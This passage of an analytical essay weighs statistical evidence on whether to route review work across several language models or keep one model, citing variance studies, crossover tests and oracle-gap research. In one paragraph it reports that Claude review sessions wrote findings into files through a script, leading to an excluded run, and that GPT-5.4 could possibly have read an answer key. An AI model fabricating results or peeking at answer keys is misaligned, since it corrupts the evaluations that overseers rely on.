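Decompositions of quality data are harder to find. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models up to 30 times each on six benchmarks, including programming, science problems, arithmetic puzzles and sonnet writing. It then divided the variance in the answers' scores among several sources in a fixed order. The benchmarks, the models, the individual questions and the interactions among them accounted for 71.9% of the variance. The largest parts were the difficulty of the questions, the interaction between model and benchmark, and the interaction between model and question.

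Run error, as the term is used here, makes up roughly a quarter of the variance in the study by Potatmitis and colleagues, and the interactions are separate from it. Variation between a model's repeated attempts at a single question falls into the residual, which was 26.7%. The 0.6% they attribute to repeated runs covers only runs that went better or worse across a whole benchmark, so it doesn't show that one run is enough.

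The interactions with benchmarks may not all reflect ability. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on sonnets in all ten of its runs. Potatmitis and colleagues interpret such zeros as a sign that the model cannot do the task. But a sonnet counts as correct only if it follows the rhyme scheme and includes three given words exactly, so a problem with the format or the length limit could also produce a zero. The analysis would count the zero as an interaction whatever its cause.

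A related experiment used one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and varied the reasoning procedure. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the simplest procedure's score from 0.11 to 0.31 but raised the score of one of the most elaborate by only 0.04, so much of the original gap between the two came from formatting.

In *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to teach ten school mathematics questions to pupils described as strong, average or weak. Trained graders checked each response against a list of criteria, so the data measure response quality. The interaction between model and item was one of the smaller ones measured so far, although it had the strongest test statistic (F = 21.75, p < 0.001).

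The published sums of squares give a partial eta squared of 71.56 / (71.56 + 588.17) = 0.11 for this interaction. With 144 graded responses per model, the variance component is (2.236 − 0.103) / 144 = 0.015. That is about 6% of the total variance and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12 on criteria that graders mostly marked 0 or 1. The F is large because there were so many responses. With ten per model instead of 144, the same components would give an expected F of about (0.103 + 10 × 0.0148) / 0.103 = 2.4.

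The F statistic may also be somewhat inflated. The design produces 600 responses, but the degrees of freedom imply 720 observations. The extra 120 could be gradings that a second person did as a check, which are not independent of the first gradings of the same responses.

The 8 degrees of freedom for items in Gao and colleagues' test match the nine criteria for adapting to a pupil, not the ten mathematics questions. The interaction is therefore a difference in which criteria each model met, although Gao and colleagues interpret it as a difference between questions. GPT-5 offered extra practice in 26% of its responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none, while Gemini gave step-by-step guidance in 95% and GPT-5 in 66%. A team can't send the practice criterion to one model and the guidance criterion to another, because a single response has to satisfy both.

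The test for an interaction between the model and the type of pupil bears on whether to use several models. The interaction was not significant for adaptation (F = 1.63, p = 0.11) or for correctness (F = 0.65, p = 0.74). The adaptation result corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for the main effect of the model. This is some evidence for using one model for all pupils, but it is weaker than it looks because in a quarter of the responses the models received only the question, with no description of the pupil to adapt to.

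Each model in that study answered each combination of question, pupil and prompt only once. There were enough combinations to separate the interaction between models and criteria from chance, but the error term includes differences between combinations as well as between runs.

### Comparing shares between studies

| Study | Data | Model | Input | Interaction | Separate from noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
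| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Ratings of earnings calls | 33.4% | 34.4% | At most 32.2% | No |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Ratings of words | Part of 51.0% | 32.1% | 16.9% | Yes, five runs |
| Lin | Ratings of interviews | 30.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% | Yes, no sampling noise |
| Gao and colleagues | Quality, by criterion | 4% | 39% | 6% | Yes, many responses |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Quality, by question | Part of 71.9% | Part of 71.9% | Part of 71.9% | Yes, up to 30 runs |

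It would be wrong to read the interaction column as a range within which a team's own interaction should fall. A share is a ratio, and everything else in the table goes into its denominator. In the invented tests below, the interaction has a variance of 1 every time:

| Test | Model | Input | Interaction | Run | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models, varied inputs | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
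| Similar models, similar inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Unequal models, similar inputs | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Similar models, similar inputs, four runs averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 44% |

In all four tests, the true gap between two models varies from input to input with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the square root of 2. The interaction's share of the variance changes because someone added a few very easy documents, included a weak model, or did more runs. The first and third tests have the same share, but in the first the inputs differ greatly and in the third the models do, and a team choosing a reviewer would treat those situations very differently.

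The size of the interaction also depends on which models and inputs are tested. Across the 12 models in *ReasonBENCH*, scores on SciBench, a set of university science problems, had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation between scores on arithmetic puzzles and scores on questions that require combining several documents was 0.12. An evaluator who tested only the first pair of benchmarks would see the models keep nearly the same order, and would miss how much that order changes between the second pair.

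Newer models can also change the result. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of their calls with two models available in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correlation between the OpenAI and Google models barely changed for sentiment (0.91 to 0.92) and rose a little for management clarity (0.68 to 0.73). It rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words, mainly because the newer models count better. The 27.9% remainder for that measure is probably out of date, while the figure for sentiment may still be about right.

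The share of variance due to models and items also depends on what the score measures. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a run of earlier "no" answers in a conversation makes a model more likely to say "no" to the next item. Twelve models judged 63 items, including pieces of code and forum comments, and each score was the change from the same model's verdict on the same item in a fresh conversation. Differences between models made up only 2.6% of the variance and differences between items 6.6%. The subtraction had already removed each model's usual verdict on each item, so these low figures do not show that the models gave similar verdicts. The rest of the variance includes both the model-by-item interaction and noise.

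Temkit also found that the earlier answers moved verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and by more on items where the model was already unsure. A team that runs twenty reviews in one conversation to save money could therefore measure an interaction caused by the order of the documents. Starting a new conversation for each review avoids this.

A team comparing its own result with a published one should convert the interaction to a standard deviation in points, then check that the scale, the kind of data and the number of runs match. Few pairs of studies will match on all three. The team's own pilot, with the models it might use and documents from its own workload, is a better guide than any figure in the table above.

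## When an interaction is a reason not to use one model

The case against relying on one model is that every model has strengths and weaknesses, which repeated runs show are too large to be chance, so no model is the best on every input. A team that uses only one model therefore gets a worse review wherever another would have done better. The loss also looks large when researchers measure it by comparing the best single model, the one with the highest average over the whole workload, with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks the best model for each input with hindsight. The difference between the two scores is the oracle gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports gaps of 11.4 to 37.2 percentage points on five benchmarks.

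An interaction is a reason to use more than one model only if the ranking of the models reverses between inputs. The reversal must also be reliable, predictable, and large enough to be worth the trouble of a second model.

### The same F, with and without a reversal

In the worked example for the analysis of variance, model A was better on both code changes and model B on both reports, so assigning the work by type raises the average from 6 to 7.5. Now suppose that B and C are weaker:

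| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Report 1 | Report 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

B's scores are all four points lower than before, and C's are all one point lower. Lowering all of a model's scores by the same amount lowers its average by that amount too, so the interaction in each cell doesn't change. With the same run error, the F for the interaction is still 12 and the variance component is still 2.75. But A now has the highest score on every input, so any input the team sends to B or C gets a review at least one point worse than A's would be.

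The F test detects whether the gaps between models vary from input to input. It does not use the models' averages, which also affect whether a gap changes sign. The gain from using B for reports is B's lead on reports multiplied by the share of reports in the workload. In the first table, that is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. In the second, B has no lead on reports, so the gain is zero.

### Testing for a crossover

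Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare two treatments in several groups of patients. Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985. They noted that an interaction usually matters less to doctors if there is no crossover and only the size of a treatment's advantage varies.

To apply the test to two review models, A and B, the team takes the average difference between them for each task type, divides it by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up the squares separately for the types where A leads and the types where B leads. The smaller sum is the test statistic, Q, which is zero if one model leads on every task type.

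With q task types, the p-value is

p = sum over h from 1 to q − 1 of [binomial probability of h in q − 1 tosses of a fair coin × chance that a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom exceeds Q].

With two types, the p-value is half the chi-square probability with one degree of freedom, and Q must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level. This means that A's lead on one type and B's lead on the other must each exceed 1.645 standard errors. With three types, the threshold rises to 4.23. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* runs the test on differences between success rates, and Held's *gailSimon*, an R function, accepts any set of differences with their standard errors, including differences in points.

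Suppose a team reviews 20 code changes and 20 reports with two runs each, and the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.45 points for each type, as in the earlier planning example. A leads by 1.5 points on code and B leads by 0.6 on reports. The 2.1-point difference between these gaps is strong evidence of an interaction (p of about 0.001). The test for a crossover gives Q = 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 and p = 0.09. The team can therefore conclude that A's advantage is smaller on reports, but not yet that B is better there.

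That result isn't evidence for using A everywhere either. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes this test and a common alternative as biased and not very powerful. If the true leads were 1.5 and 0.6 points, the team would find a significant crossover only a little more than a third of the time with this design.

Psychologists have also studied this question for decades. In 1957 Lee Cronbach, the founder of generalizability theory, urged the field to match treatments to people instead of looking for the one that is best on average. By 1975 he had become much more cautious, because interactions found in one study often failed to appear in the next, apparently because they depended on other conditions that nobody had measured.

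*Patient-Treatment Matching*, a review of such efforts in therapy, gives an example of each kind of interaction. In the first, severely depressed patients do better with one therapy while mildly depressed patients do equally well with either, so a clinic can offer that therapy to everyone. In the second, patients with strong sociopathic traits did better with coping-skills training, and patients without them did better with relationship-focused therapy. Only the second pattern is a reason to offer both therapies. Cronbach's experience suggests checking such a pattern on new patients first, and a team that finds a crossover between models should likewise check it on new documents.

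### How chance imitates specialisation

Oracle gaps are even easier to misread than interactions, because luck also raises an oracle's score. Suppose two models each catch the main error in half of their runs, on every input. No choice between them can then do better than 50%. But if an evaluator runs each model once and counts the oracle as correct whenever either succeeds, the oracle scores 75%, since both models fail only a quarter of the time. If the evaluator instead picks the model that succeeded in the first run and scores it on a second run, the result falls back to 50%.

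Averaging several runs before choosing the better model reduces the error slowly:

| Runs per model | Apparent score of the oracle | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 50 | 54% | 50% |

The 75% also depends on the two models succeeding independently. If each succeeds half the time, the figure would be 50% if they succeeded on the same occasions and 100% if they succeeded on opposite ones (Chen, 2026, *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*). The best score from committing to one model is 50% in every case.

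Chen therefore separates two scores that a single-run oracle mixes. The first comes from a selector that is given each model's chance of success on each question and picks one model to answer it. The second comes from running every model and keeping any correct answer. For 11 small open models with 30 responses per question, the scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were 87.7% and 91.3%. Routing cannot gain the extra 3.5 points, because that requires 11 calls per question and someone who can recognise the correct answer.

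For pools of quite different models, luck seems to account for only a small part of the gap. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and corrected the oracle for this bias. They worked out how the oracle's score falls as the number of runs grows, then extrapolated to an unlimited number. The averages over the benchmarks were:

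| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% |
| Oracle that commits to one model, corrected | 88.8% |
| The same oracle, uncorrected | 89.4% |
| Best answer after seeing one run of every model | 91.7% |
| Best answer after seeing ten runs of every model | 95.2% |

The correction narrows the gap from 7.0 points to 6.4, but its effect varies by benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowers the oracle from 53.6% to 49.1%, still far above the best model's 35.8%. The size of the correction is uncertain because Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that the bias follows a predictable curve only with about 50 runs or more, and they had ten.

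All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, and the paper's headline figures are its most favourable ones. Its subtitle states that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average reduction in errors when a judge that is free and never wrong picks the best from ten runs of each of the 21 models. The average cost per question rises from $0.17 to $9.34, excluding the cost of the judge.

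Compared with committing to one model, the reported reduction in errors is 54%, an average of sixteen percentages. Some of these are large because hardly any errors were left to remove. On one Python test, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction. The reduction is 36% when calculated from the average scores. But the underlying gap is 6.4 points either way, and it is evidence that models from different developers succeed on different questions.

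*The Routing Plateau* provides similar evidence. It collected ten responses from each of nine models on 5,000 questions and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its responses were. The oracle's score stayed close to its single-run value of 82.7%. This check removes only some of the luck, because a model that is right half the time can still get or miss a majority by chance.

Nearly identical models give the opposite result. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained one vision-language model five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They tested each version on 240 new problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and counted a problem as covered if a version solved it in at least 10% of its attempts. An oracle that chose the best version for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the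 best single version.

To find out how much of that was luck, they randomly reassigned the 80 responses to each problem among the five versions. This removes any real specialisation, yet the average gap was still 9.6 points. When they chose the version for each problem using half of the responses and scored the choice on the other half, the gap was 2.0 points. A second shuffle also preserved each model's total number of successes, so that a generally better model would not look like a specialist. Neither shuffle gave a significant result at the 10% threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.06).

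Cakiroglu and colleagues do not conclude that the specialisation was zero. In simulations with a true gap of about five points, their tests detected the gap half the time with 16 responses per problem and 90% of the time with 64. A team with two runs per cell has far less power on any one input, so it should compare task types instead.

A review team choosing among models from different developers is closer to the situation of Fowler and colleagues than to five copies of one model. The team can measure how much of its own gap is real by choosing models on one run and scoring those choices on another. Wang (2026) did this for video generators in *VidRouteBench*, using 150 prompts and four combinations of model and settings. The gap was 0.426 when Wang chose and scored on the same run, and 0.199 when the scores came from a second run, so 47% of it was reproducible. The interaction in the same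 data had an F of 4.47 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³, so even a p-value this small can occur when more than half of the apparent gain is luck.

### What anyone could know before the review

A reproducible difference is useful only if someone can recognise which inputs it applies to. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb distinguish three gains over the best single model. The oracle's gain counts every question on which the best model fails and another succeeds. The knowable gain is what a perfect selector would achieve using only information available before any model answers, such as the text of the question or its task type. The achieved gain is what a trained router adds on new questions. The knowable gain can't be negative or exceed the oracle's gain, but a trained router can do worse than the best single model.

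On the yes-or-no logic puzzles to which two models gave opposite answers, the oracle gains 122 of 250 questions, but someone who knows only that the input is a logic puzzle gains nothing by switching models.

Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of 200 to 300 questions each. They also corrected the confidence intervals, because evaluators usually pick the best single model from the same scores they use to measure the gap. The highest of eight scores is partly luck, so an interval that treats the winner as if it had been chosen in advance is too narrow. Their method computes an interval for the oracle and one for each model, all wide enough to hold at once with 95% confidence. The lower limit for the gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models.

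| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle | Gap in points (95% interval) | Best router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 (1.6 to 18.1) | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 (16.2 to 39.3) | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 (4.1 to 35.6) | 1.5 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 (18.1 to 42.6) | 2.3 |

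The oracle gap is significant on all four benchmarks, and the best router captured 7.5% to 14.4% of it. Even those gains are uncertain, since they amount to three to eight questions per benchmark. Shihab and colleagues calculated an interval for the best of eleven policies (the eight single models and three routers). On every benchmark, the interval started at zero and its upper end was between 12 and 21 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful router.

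The oracle gap probably includes a good deal of lucky guessing. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options. If eight models each picked a letter independently at random, at least one would be right on 90% of questions, which is close to the oracle's scores on MMLU and HellaSwag. The models answered deterministically, so a second run would only repeat the same guesses, but changing the order of the options might expose them.

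The comparison also provides little evidence about assigning work by task type. Its baseline was the best model for each benchmark, so a router could gain only by telling apart questions within one benchmark. Lee's questions are divided into seven task types, so they can be used to test assignment by type. On 29 of the 294 questions, the best single model failed and some other model was right in both runs. Using the best model for each task type recovers 21 of the 29. Lee chose those models and scored them on the same questions, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result suggests that much of the predictable difference between models is between kinds of work that anyone can recognise.

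Cakiroglu and colleagues derive a break-even rule for routers. Let D be the share of inputs on which some models do well enough and others don't, and let L be the oracle gap. A router beats the best single model only if it picks an inadequate model on less than L/D of those inputs. Suppose that out of 100 documents, A alone does well enough on 20 and B alone on 10. Then D is 30% and L is 10%, so the router has to be wrong on fewer than 10 of those 30 documents to beat always choosing A, which is wrong on exactly 10. A router that is right on 60% of the 30 is better than a coin toss but would still do worse than always choosing A.

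For the five geometry models, the break-even error was 48.2%. Three routers that used the problem's text to choose a model had errors of 51.8%, 50.0% and 41.1%, and none had a gain clearly above zero.

In another experiment, Cakiroglu and colleagues produced specialists by training one model longer on geometry and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. Each then had the higher average on its own kind of problem, and both shuffling tests detected the specialisation (p < 0.001). Sending each problem to the model trained on its kind still didn't help at the 10% threshold, because the geometry model, which was stronger overall, reached that threshold more often on both kinds of problem. At a 70% threshold, the same assignment covered 1.9 percentage points more problems than the best single model (interval 0 to 4.0). A team may therefore need no specialist if its review model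 only has to find one serious error, but it might need one if every review has to be dependable.

### When one model is enough

The strongest reason to keep one model is a large average lead. The size of the lead matters relative to how much the gap between the two models varies. Suppose the interaction variance is 1 on a ten-point scale, so that the true gap between A and B varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, the possible gains are:

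| A's average lead | Inputs on which B is really better | Gain from perfect choices | Gain if a fifth of the variation is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 point | 24% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 points | 8% | 0.05 | Below 0.01 |

The last column uses roughly the degree of predictability that Wang found for video generators, where a formula based on the prompt's text explained on average 20.5% of each option's interaction. When B trails by one point on average, it is still better on a quarter of the inputs, but a selector with that much information gains almost nothing, because its predictions are rarely certain enough to justify choosing B, and B usually wins by only a little.

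Task types can do better than this if the difference between models is concentrated in them, as it was in the first worked table. Wang also found a gain when the options were close. A router trained on the prompts improved quality by 0.188 at equal cost, compared with 0.010 when Wang shuffled its training data. With the same method, Wang found almost nothing to predict among twelve commercial video models, each with one setting. Wang attributes the difference to the cheap settings in the first pool, because the text of a prompt is a good indication of whether a cheap setting will be enough. If so, a team has a reason to vary how much it spends on each input, which it can do with a single model.

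The gain can also be trivial because every serious candidate is already good. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 30 runs per problem. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano was right 96.13% of the time and the larger Nemotron Super 96.09%. Nano did better on 41 problems and Super on 46, so there were many reversals. But a selector that always picked the best model for each problem would have scored only 97.40%, a gain of 1.27 points. Chen notes that even this figure is slightly too high, because the same runs were used to choose the models and to score them.

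With only one run per problem, the oracle score would have been between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which run was used. Running Nano three times produced at least one correct answer about as often as running all three models once. A team that can make extra calls and recognise a correct answer would have gained about as much from repeating Nano as from adding the other two models.

Chen's result applies where the best model has little left to improve, as in competition mathematics. Reviewing leaves more room for a second model. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the best reviewers had F1 scores of only about 40%, so review models may still differ enough to matter.

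Unpredictability is the hardest of these reasons to establish, because a failed router shows only that one method found no pattern in one set of inputs. Another method might find one. But until a team has a rule that picks the better model on new inputs, the model with the best average performance is still the better choice.

### A decision rule

The following steps apply to quality data from a crossed comparison, and most of them use scores that the team already has.

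1. *Set the minimum gain before scoring.* Along with its task types and the mix of its workload, the team writes down the smallest improvement that would justify maintaining a second model. Lee did this by deciding to build a router only if the oracle gap was at least five percentage points. The gap came to 9.9 points, but Lee still built no router, because only six of the 294 questions remained to be gained after choosing a model for each task type and language. A better quantity for the minimum is therefore the gain from the assignment the team would really use.

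2. *Check the interaction against run error.* If the interaction is no larger than chance differences between runs would produce, and the test had enough inputs to detect a useful one, the team uses the model with the best average.

3. *Look at the order within each task type.* If one model leads on every type, the team uses it for everything, however small the p-value of the interaction. If two models are tied on a type, the overall leader can do that work too.

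4. *Test any reversal.* The team applies the Gail–Simon test, with standard errors that treat the inputs as random, and calculates an interval for the rival's lead on the types where it comes first.

5. *Choose on some inputs and score on others.* The team splits the inputs of each type in half, picks the best model for each type on one half, and compares that assignment with the best single model from the same half, using the scores from the other half. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the advantage of having picked the winners from the scores that measure them, and it includes the risk of picking the wrong one.

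6. *Compare the gain with the minimum.* The team weights the gain by each type's share of the workload. If the gain clears the minimum and its interval excludes zero, the team assigns the models by type. If the gain is clearly below the minimum, it keeps one model. If the interval is too wide to tell, it keeps the best single model for now and tests more inputs of the type in dispute.

In the earlier example, A led by 1.5 points on code and B led by 0.6 on reports. Using A for code and B for reports would gain 0.3 points over using A alone if half the workload is reports, and 0.12 points if a fifth is. A team that requires a gain of at least 0.2 points can stop testing and use A alone if a fifth of its workload is reports, unless B's true lead is much larger than the measured one. If half its workload is reports, it should use A for now and test both models on more reports. If B's true lead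 is 0.6 points, about 70 reports with two runs each would give an 80% chance of confirming it. The team doesn't need to test on more code changes, because A's lead there is already clear.

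## Do models rank differently on different kinds of review?

In Song's experiment with planted errors, the ranking of the models reverses between code and documents. This could be a reason to use two models, but the evidence is much stronger for documents than for code. Other studies compare models within code review or within the review of research papers. In those studies, the same model usually ranks first across groups of inputs, even when the models disagree widely about individual papers.

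### Code and documents

Song had ten set-ups review each of the 30 artifacts three times, for 900 sessions. Four set-ups used Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the artifacts and planted the 150 errors. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that the artifact was meant to fulfil.

Song's main comparison is between Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 with the request. Claude's F1 was higher on code (40.7% to 37.2%), and GPT-5.4's was higher on technical tutorials (42.1% to 24.5%). But Claude had seen only the artifact. When GPT-5.4 also saw only the artifact, Claude's lead on code was larger:

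| F1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 23.4% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 25.6% | 15.4% |

Song gives no intervals for these figures and did not test the reversal. Showing a crossover requires a convincing lead in each direction, and only the other models' lead over Claude on tutorials comes close to convincing. All six set-ups with other developers' models scored between 30.1% and 42.1% on tutorials, while the four Claude set-ups scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. General ability can't easily explain this gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Claude on tutorials despite a lower F1 over all artifacts.

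The scoring rules may have produced part of the gap. A finding needs 2 points to count as correct, and naming the right line number earns 3. Reviewers of code usually give line numbers, but reviewers of a tutorial may name a section instead, so their findings depend more on matching Korean keywords in the answer key. Claude's English reviews in the first run would therefore have lost more on tutorials than on code. But language can't explain the whole gap, because the other Claude set-ups wrote mostly in Korean in that run and still did worse on tutorials than every other model over all their runs.

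Claude's lead on code is less reliable. Its F1 over all 30 artifacts was 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. With swings that large, a 3.5-point lead on ten code modules means little, and even the 10.9-point lead under the same prompt could be chance. Adding the request raised GPT-5.4's F1 by 7.4 points on code and lowered it by 10.4 points on scripts, where it fell from above Claude to below.

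The lead on code also depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 with the request found 40.0% of the planted errors in code, and Claude found 36.7%. Claude had the higher F1 because 46.9% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. A team that minds missed bugs more than false alarms would prefer GPT-5.4 on code as well, so it would see no crossover.

Song, the study's only author, could not check the Claude results against the model's raw output, because the sessions that ran the reviews had transcribed the findings into files. Song excluded one run of a different Claude set-up, in which 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining Claude results come from the same process. A smaller doubt is that GPT-5.4 could have read the answer key, because it ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. None of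 its findings mentions the key, but Song has no record of which directory it was.

Claude also wrote everything it reviewed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it reviews tutorials in general poorly or only its own. The difference matters to a team whose reports are written by people. In a smaller test, Song had three models check Claude's analyses of 12 news articles. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 24.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8% and Claude 20.7%. The order is the same as on tutorials, but the gap is much smaller, and Claude was again reviewing its own work.

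### Does a model review its own code best?

Song suggests that Claude did well on code because the model that wrote it shares an understanding of its structure. Testing this requires at least two authors. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running them and returned a final program. Hidden tests decided whether the program was correct:

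| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude leads in both rows, by 8.6 points on its own drafts and 5.2 on GPT-5.5's, so these results don't show that each model reviews its own code best. The first lead is significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03). The second is a difference of six programs, and the paper gives no test of it. A team choosing between these two reviewers would use Claude whichever model wrote the draft.

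Whether a review helped did depend on which model wrote the draft. GPT-5.5's reviews repaired 21 of its own failing drafts and broke 6 working ones. On Claude's drafts, they repaired 3 and broke 13. Xiang and colleagues conclude that Claude should review GPT-5.5's drafts, but not the reverse. Most of that asymmetry would arise if Claude were better at both writing and reviewing, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

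Their measure also differs from ordinary review because the reviewer had to submit a finished program instead of a list of problems. One repair they describe only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the answer. If such repairs were common, part of the gain on GPT-5.5's drafts had little to do with finding bugs.

### Different kinds of code

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real changes from eight well-known software projects. All five received the same prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both sets:

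| F1 | Planted bugs | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 6.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 80.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 77.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.3% | 3.8% |

Haiku ranks first on both kinds of review, but the order below it changes, and MiniMax falls from second to last. Kumar and colleagues did not test any of these differences. The changes could matter only to a team that has ruled Haiku out, and even then Sonnet would be the natural choice for both kinds of review, because it is nearly tied with MiniMax on planted bugs.

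The very low scores on real changes are probably due as much to the answer key as to the models. Kumar and colleagues collected bug fixes and labeled the lines that each fix removed or altered as the bugs. A competent reviewer might have no reason to object to a line that the change already corrects. The researchers also tested the two Claude models on 50 other real changes, using an answer key of human-written comments that a good review should contain. Haiku scored 36.4% and Sonnet 27.1%, so Haiku still led with a better key and a different judge.

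The choice of measure can reverse the order, as in Song's experiment. Haiku found more of the errors (29.3% to 24.8% over all 150 changes), while a larger share of Sonnet's findings were right (55.8% to 48.6%). Sonnet also scored higher (54.3% to 48.5%) when Kumar and colleagues gave serious errors more weight in the F1. A team that wants every possible problem flagged and a team that wants few interruptions could pick different models from the same scores. Each team would still use one model for all its code, so this isn't a reason to run both.

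The types of bug don't provide a reason either. All five models found about 70% of the security problems. Haiku found 24.5% of the logic errors, and the other four found between 12.7% and 19.6%. GLM-5 Turbo found 4.5% of the performance bugs, and the others found none. Even if that small lead were real, it couldn't guide the choice of model, because nobody knows which kind of bug a change contains before reviewing it.

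The study was part of a project at VibeOps, which sells code-review software, and it recommends Haiku as the main model for such products. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the unclear cases, which may have helped the two Claude models against the other three.

### What a second reviewer finds

Two reviewers can find more errors than one even if one model is better on every kind of input. Song compared pairs of reviews using the first run of each set-up. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85, a gain of 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

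That comparison both mixes models and replaces a Claude review with one from GPT-5.4, which found more errors on its own. Song therefore also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where no call had failed, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The gain from mixing was only 4.1 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Most of the 14 points may therefore come from using GPT-5.4, regardless of which model it is paired with. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

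The two models' correct findings overlap slightly less than those from two runs of one model. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined correct findings, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. Differences in how many errors each session finds can also lower the overlap, so the six-point gap is weak evidence that the models tend to miss different errors.

Song also tested the idea on ReaLMistake, an older benchmark of errors in answers by language models. Adding Claude 3 Opus as the second reviewer found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than a second review by the original model (interval −1.2 to 2.2). Wherever the mixed pair caught more faulty answers, it also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if the added model just flagged answers more readily.

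Kumar and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion. They report that combining Haiku's findings with those of any other model lowered F1 from 36.5% to between 30.4% and 33.3%. Their figures can't be right as described. They say they kept every finding that either model made, which can't reduce the share of errors found, yet that share fell from 29.3% to 22.6% when they added Sonnet's findings to Haiku's. The share of findings that were correct rose, as you'd expect if they had kept only the findings that both models made.

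Their claim that the models largely detect the same bugs is also doubtful. All five models found something in 55 of the 150 changes, none did in 19, and only some did in the other 76. A second model could therefore help with many changes, though these counts don't show that it would.

### Research papers in different fields

For research papers, field is the natural task type because an editor can see it before choosing a reviewer. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. For seven areas of machine learning, covering 3,684 papers, they calculated how closely each model's ranking matched the human reviewers' ranking. This comes closer to measuring quality than the ratings alone, although human reviewers often disagree with each other.

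Qin and colleagues tested whether the differences between models varied by area and found no sign of it (F = 0.24, adjusted p = 0.76). But they used Tukey's test, which can miss a complete reversal.

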